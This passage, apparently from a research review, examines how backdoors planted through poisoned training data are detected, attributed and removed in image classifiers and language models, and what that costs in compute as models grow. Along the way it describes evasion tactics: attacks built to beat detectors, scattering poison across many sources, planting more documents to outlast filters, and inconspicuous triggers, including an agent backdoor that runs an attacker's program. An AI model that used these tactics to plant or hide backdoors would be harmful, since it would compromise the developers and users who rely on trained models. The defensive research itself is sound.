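1. Train one image classifier on clean pictures plus a number of poisoned ones, and another on the same total number of clean pictures.
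2. Pick one of the two classifiers by flipping a coin.
3. Give it to the detector, together with a small set of trusted pictures.
4. The detector must say whether the classifier is poisoned.

In the repair game, the defender adjusts a poisoned model using the trusted pictures. The attacker is scored by the attack's success rate after the repair, provided ordinary accuracy has fallen by no more than two percentage points.

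Their detector has no access to the clean classifier, so it makes a reference by repairing a copy of the suspect model. For each class, it searches for a pattern that makes the suspect model predict that class but leaves the repaired copy's predictions correct. This helps separate planted triggers from natural weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, an older method with no reference found a pattern that looked like an aeroplane and made the model predict "airplane", though nobody had planted it. A repaired copy would probably respond to that pattern too, so the new search tends to avoid it.

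The table shows the results for an attack that adds a small patch and changes the label.

| Dataset | Poisoned pictures | Attack success rate | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 80% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 57% |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 96% |

Five poisoned pictures out of 50,000 produced a fairly reliable backdoor, and the detector did barely better than chance at detecting it. Detection alone would do little to stop this attacker, but weaker poisoning is also easier to repair. Removing a backdoor planted with ten pictures reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with nearly two points for one planted with 2,000. Repair reduced the success rate of all six published attacks to 5% or less when the trusted pictures amounted to 1% of the training set on CIFAR-10, or 2.5% on ImageNet.

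Lukas and Kerschbaum then designed two attacks against their own defences. The first, which only poisons data, still succeeded at least 35% of the time after repair, but the detector found it easily. In the second, the attacker controls the whole training process and confines the backdoor to a small part of the weights. This attack kept a success rate of at least 75%, and the detector's AUROC was no higher than 66%. The researchers found no data-only attack that both escaped detection and survived repair.

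This trade-off appeared in a small set of attacks, measured with one detector, and a different detector could reverse part of it. Adding poison made the attacks on whole models easier to detect, but it also hides each poisoned example from leave-one-out retraining. An attacker who expects the developer to test examples one at a time therefore has a reason to add more.

It is also unclear whether the trade-off holds for language models. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested only image classifiers, including one based on CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and captions. Backdoors in the CLIP-based classifier were easier to detect but harder to remove than those in the smaller network, and the same might be true of larger language models.

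The results of Hu and colleagues only partly fit this pattern. Their backdoors succeeded more often in larger models, and training on clean data did not remove them, although that training was meant to teach new skills rather than repair the model. However, the ordinary words in a file path were a much more effective trigger than the rare string, and would also attract less attention. Petrowitsch and colleagues likewise found that hiding the classical-music backdoor from two kinds of comparison did not weaken it. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure both how well backdoors are detected and how well they survive repair in the same language models.

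### Methods that still need a tailored attack

The De-Pois filter did badly against attacks that other researchers designed against it. Yang and colleagues designed an attack against their own method, which compares suspect pictures with trusted ones. Khaddaj and colleagues' datamodel search, Δ-Influence, and the Concept Influence method for tracing behaviour in language models were tested mainly on attacks that take no account of the detector. Their published success rates therefore apply to attackers who do not know about these methods or do not try to avoid them.

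Petrowitsch and colleagues advise combining weight comparison with another method. That combination also needs to be tested against a backdoor built to evade both methods at once.

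## What the comparisons cost as models grow

An auditor can compare a suspect model's outputs with its base model's in a few seconds of computing time, but a developer who wants to know which documents introduced a backdoor may need as much computation as the original training run, or many times more.

Two rules of thumb give the approximate cost of most of these methods. Running a model on a text takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also has to calculate gradients, which takes about twice as long again. For a model with N parameters and a text of D tokens,

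forward pass ≈ 2ND, training ≈ 6ND.

Take a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens. Training it requires

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations.

A recent GPU can carry out about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. At that speed, training the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 29,000 GPU-hours, or 29 hours on a thousand GPUs. Hu and colleagues came close to this speed when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model in 4.5 days on 16 H200 GPUs.

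A hundred retrainings on random halves of the data take fifty times as much compute as one training run on all of it, and would occupy those thousand GPUs for two months. A hundred is also a small number for this kind of experiment, since the datamodel search used 100,000 image classifiers per attack.

Comparing outputs with an existing base model is at the other extreme. Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, runs both models on 30,000 token positions. For two 7-billion-parameter models, this takes

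2 × 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 30,000 = 8.4 × 10¹⁴ operations,

or roughly two GPU-seconds. But the result is a list of words that hint at what fine-tuning taught the model. The method never looks at the training data, so it can't identify a single poisoned example.

| Task, for the 7-billion-parameter model | Operations | GPU time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare outputs with the base model | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2 seconds | Words hinting at the planted behaviour |
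| Measure the loss on every training document, at one checkpoint | 1.4 × 10²² | 9,700 hours | One point on each document's learning curve |
| Calculate a gradient for every training document | 4.2 × 10²² | 29,000 hours | A ranking of documents, once someone has seen the behaviour |
| Retrain without a small suspect group | 4.2 × 10²² | 29,000 hours | The effect of that group |
| Retrain on 100 random halves | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million hours | Estimated effects of many documents or sources |

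### The price of attribution

Gradient-based attribution calculates a gradient for every training example, which takes the same operations as training on that example. A full pass over the data therefore takes as much computation as one epoch of training. When training lasts many epochs, attribution can take much less computation than retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, reports about 5,700 hours on H100 GPUs to train 275 models for 40 epochs each. Influence scoring for the five main models took 190 hours on slower L40S GPUs. Developers who pretrain a large model for a single epoch save much less, because one attribution pass takes about as much computation as training again.

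The gradients also need storage. A full gradient has one number per weight, or about 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number. A training set of a trillion tokens might contain a billion documents, whose gradients would fill 14 exabytes. Investigators therefore compress each gradient before saving it. They also need the inverse Hessian, which can exceed 80 gigabytes for one layer of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) even after compression.

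*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied gradient attribution to a complete pretraining dataset of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, using a model with 8 billion parameters. The method stored 65,536 numbers per passage, or about 48 terabytes in total at two bytes per number. By the rule above, calculating the gradients would take about 5,300 GPU-hours.

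The largest recent runs on big models cover only fine-tuning data. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses each gradient further by storing a table of numbers as the product of two thin ones. If these are a single column and a single row, a 100-by-100 table takes 200 numbers instead of 10,000. *LoRIF* also keeps only the most important directions of the Hessian.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) avoids calculating a gradient for each example. It assigns the training examples to 1,000 overlapping subsets and, for each subset, trains a small add-on that shifts the model's predictions roughly as training on that subset would. A regression similar to Lin and colleagues' then estimates each example's influence from the 1,000 shifts.

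| Work | Model size | Data covered | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens of pretraining text | About 5,300 GPU-hours, estimated from the rule |
| Dagli and colleagues | 1.38 billion | 18.2 billion tokens of pretraining text | 9.9 hours |
| Li, Le and colleagues | 7 billion | 2.2 million fine-tuning examples | 68 to 72 hours on one H200 |
| Li, Le and colleagues | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | 186 to 200 hours on two H200s |

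Once the gradients are stored, further queries are fast. For the 70-billion-parameter model, scoring every training example against 1,000 outputs took 4 to 14 minutes. The compressed gradients took up 334 to 1,335 gibibytes.

The scores only roughly predict what retraining would do. On GPT-2 small, Li, Le and colleagues compared the predictions with the results of retraining on random halves of the data and found a correlation of at most 0.34. EK-FAC reached 0.39 but took 20 hours to score 487 outputs, while their method took about five minutes. Retraining the two larger models this way would have taken too much compute, so the researchers instead trained each model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and checked whether the output became more likely.

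STRIDE's shortcut assumes that only a few examples have much influence on any one output. Dagli and colleagues calculate that about 617 subsets would be enough to find 50 influential examples among 11.4 million. The same formula gives about 2,700 subsets for 250 poisoned documents with similar influence, more than the 1,000 subsets Dagli and colleagues used.

Other projects speed up the gradient computation itself. *dattri-LLM* (2026) is a software library that runs, on average, 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier libraries. *Traceprop* (2026) saves compressed gradients while the model trains, which avoids one or two later passes over the data. A developer has to set up Traceprop before training, so it can't help someone who receives a finished model.

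Scoring a small random sample saves compute but misses most of the poisoned documents. *Under the Influence* (2026) scores a random sample to study grammar and facts, because scoring the full dataset would have taken too much compute even for models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. If a dataset had 250 poisoned documents, a 1% sample would contain two or three of them. If Diff Mining has turned up suspicious words, an investigator could instead search for documents containing them and calculate gradients only for those. If the search kept one document in a thousand, the 7-billion-parameter example would take 29 GPU-hours instead of 29,000, but the search would miss poison that doesn't contain the words.

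### The same amount of poison in more data

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents when the developer trains on more data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

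The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was about as easy to poison as the smallest model, although it saw over 20 times as much clean text. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

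The investigator's work therefore grows with model size, while the attacker's stays nearly the same. Developers often use about 20 training tokens per parameter, so doubling a model's size doubles its training data and quadruples the computing needed to train it or to search that data with gradients.

| Model | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | One gradient for every document |
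|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 30 GPU-hours |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 14,000 GPU-hours |
| 7 billion parameters, as in the example | 1 trillion | 0.00004% | 29,000 GPU-hours |

The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the dataset. Among a billion documents, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean ones produces ten million false alarms, compared with ten thousand in the earlier example with a million documents. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean document in four million.

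The constant count helps the defender in one way, because an incomplete clean-up may be enough. A filter that removes 60% of the 250 documents leaves 100, too few for this backdoor. But an attacker who expects such a filter can plant 2,500 documents, and the filter would then have to remove 96% of them to leave 100.

More complicated backdoors can require far more poison. Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor during pretraining and did not test whether it would survive later safety training. Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's program, in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never worked once the models had been through all the later training. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, it worked at least once in 32 attempts on 21% of prompts in the 1.7-billion-parameter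 model, but on less than 1% in the other two. These were single runs, so part of the difference may be luck. Nobody has yet shown whether this kind of backdoor also needs a fixed, though larger, number of documents regardless of model size.

### Testing the data on a smaller model

Developers often try out training data on a small proxy model before using it for a large one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) tested how well this works by training models of several sizes on ten datasets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of models with 760 million, although the small ones took 175 times less computing to train. Models with 40 million parameters took 370 times less computing, but their losses tracked those of the large models clearly less well on two of the six test sets.

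The small models were useful even on tasks where they did no better than guessing, because their loss still showed which datasets helped. For a backdoor, this suggests measuring the probability a small model assigns to the planted answer instead of checking whether the model generates it. However, these experiments compared losses on ordinary text and benchmarks, where a backdoor would hardly show.

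A proxy model's results also depend on how developers train it. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 ways of preparing training data. A small change in the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, could reverse which of two datasets looked better. When they used learning rates at least 30 times lower than usual, the rankings from a 125-million-parameter model agreed closely with those from a carefully tuned one-billion-parameter model. This fix may not work for finding backdoors, because a model that takes such small steps might not learn a backdoor from a few hundred documents.

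The near-constant poison count also makes small proxies less reliable, because developers usually train smaller models on less data. The 57-million-parameter models would need only about 7.5% as many tokens as the large ones. If an attacker scattered 250 poisoned documents through the full dataset, a random 7.5% of it would contain about 19, far fewer than the number that failed to implant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The proxy would look clean even though the large model had the backdoor. Training the proxy on all the data avoids this, but then it reduces training compute by a factor of only 13 instead of 175.

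Experiments with poisoned models of different sizes give mixed support for using proxies. The gibberish backdoor worked about equally well in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues, triggered by ordinary words in a file path, worked on 13% of prompts in their smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. Results for the middle model ranged from 24% to 84% across three training runs, so a single proxy could be badly misleading. When the poison imitated conversations instead of stating the rule in ordinary prose, the smallest model showed no backdoor and the largest showed a weak one.

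Tests on a small model can also overstate the danger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies poison in public discussions that makes a model favour one name over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that random corruption of the training data does relatively more damage to general performance in larger models, and that the damage also depends on the stage of training. Developers therefore can't apply the same correction for size to every kind of poison.

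The most encouraging result for proxies concerns toxic language. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Coalson and colleagues scored documents using influence functions on a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Selecting individual tokens and discouraging the model from learning them worked much better, and the same selection reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to one billion parameters. However, toxic language appears without a trigger, so the researchers knew what to measure.

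### Removing whole sources

Testing sources instead of documents leaves fewer candidates. If the billion documents in the example came from 1,000 sources, leaving out one source at a time would take 1,000 training runs, which is still far too many. A developer who knows the trigger and suspects that one source contains all the poison can use binary search, as with checkpoints. Each run leaves out half of the remaining candidates and keeps every source already cleared. If the backdoor disappears, the poisoned source is among those left out. Ten runs are enough to identify one source among 1,000. Together they use about as much compute as nine full training runs, or 260,000 GPU-hours.

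The search fails if the 250 documents come from 250 websites, because no single source is responsible. Poison in public discussions could easily be scattered this way. A source that contains poison can also be mostly clean. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, so a developer who removed Wikipedia would discard at least 14 clean tokens for every poisoned one.

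Adding up the attribution scores of all documents in a source gives a wrong estimate of the effect of removing them as a group, so it can't replace retraining. Matlin and colleagues warn that documents with opposite effects can also cancel out within a large category. They also argue that comparisons between attribution and simpler ways of choosing data should count all the computation, including the initial scoring and any test runs. A method that returns a ranking in minutes may have required months of GPU time to prepare.

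### Retraining only the last stage

Repeated retraining is practical when the poison is in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model once on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 1.5 GPU-hours, so a hundred runs, each on a random half of the examples, take about 73 GPU-hours.

The table uses figures from Hu and colleagues to compare stages of a real training pipeline. It gives GPU-hours, calculated from the number of GPUs and the time each stage took.

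| Model size | Pretraining | Training on example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 422 | 32 | 3 | 32 |
| 1.7 billion | 710 | 38 | 3 | 32 |
| 4 billion | 1,728 | 62 | 3 | 36 |

For the largest model, all the later stages together took about 6% as long as pretraining. Training a hundred times on random halves of the example answers would still take about 3,100 GPU-hours, nearly twice as many as pretraining the model once. Pretraining a hundred times on random halves of the pretraining data would take 86,000 GPU-hours.

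This approach can find only poison that entered during fine-tuning. The agent backdoor came from pretraining, so an investigator would spend those 3,100 GPU-hours searching clean data. If the developer knows the trigger, a better first step is to repeat the fine-tuning once with only trusted examples, which takes about 62 GPU-hours for this model. If the backdoor still appears, the poison was already in the base model.
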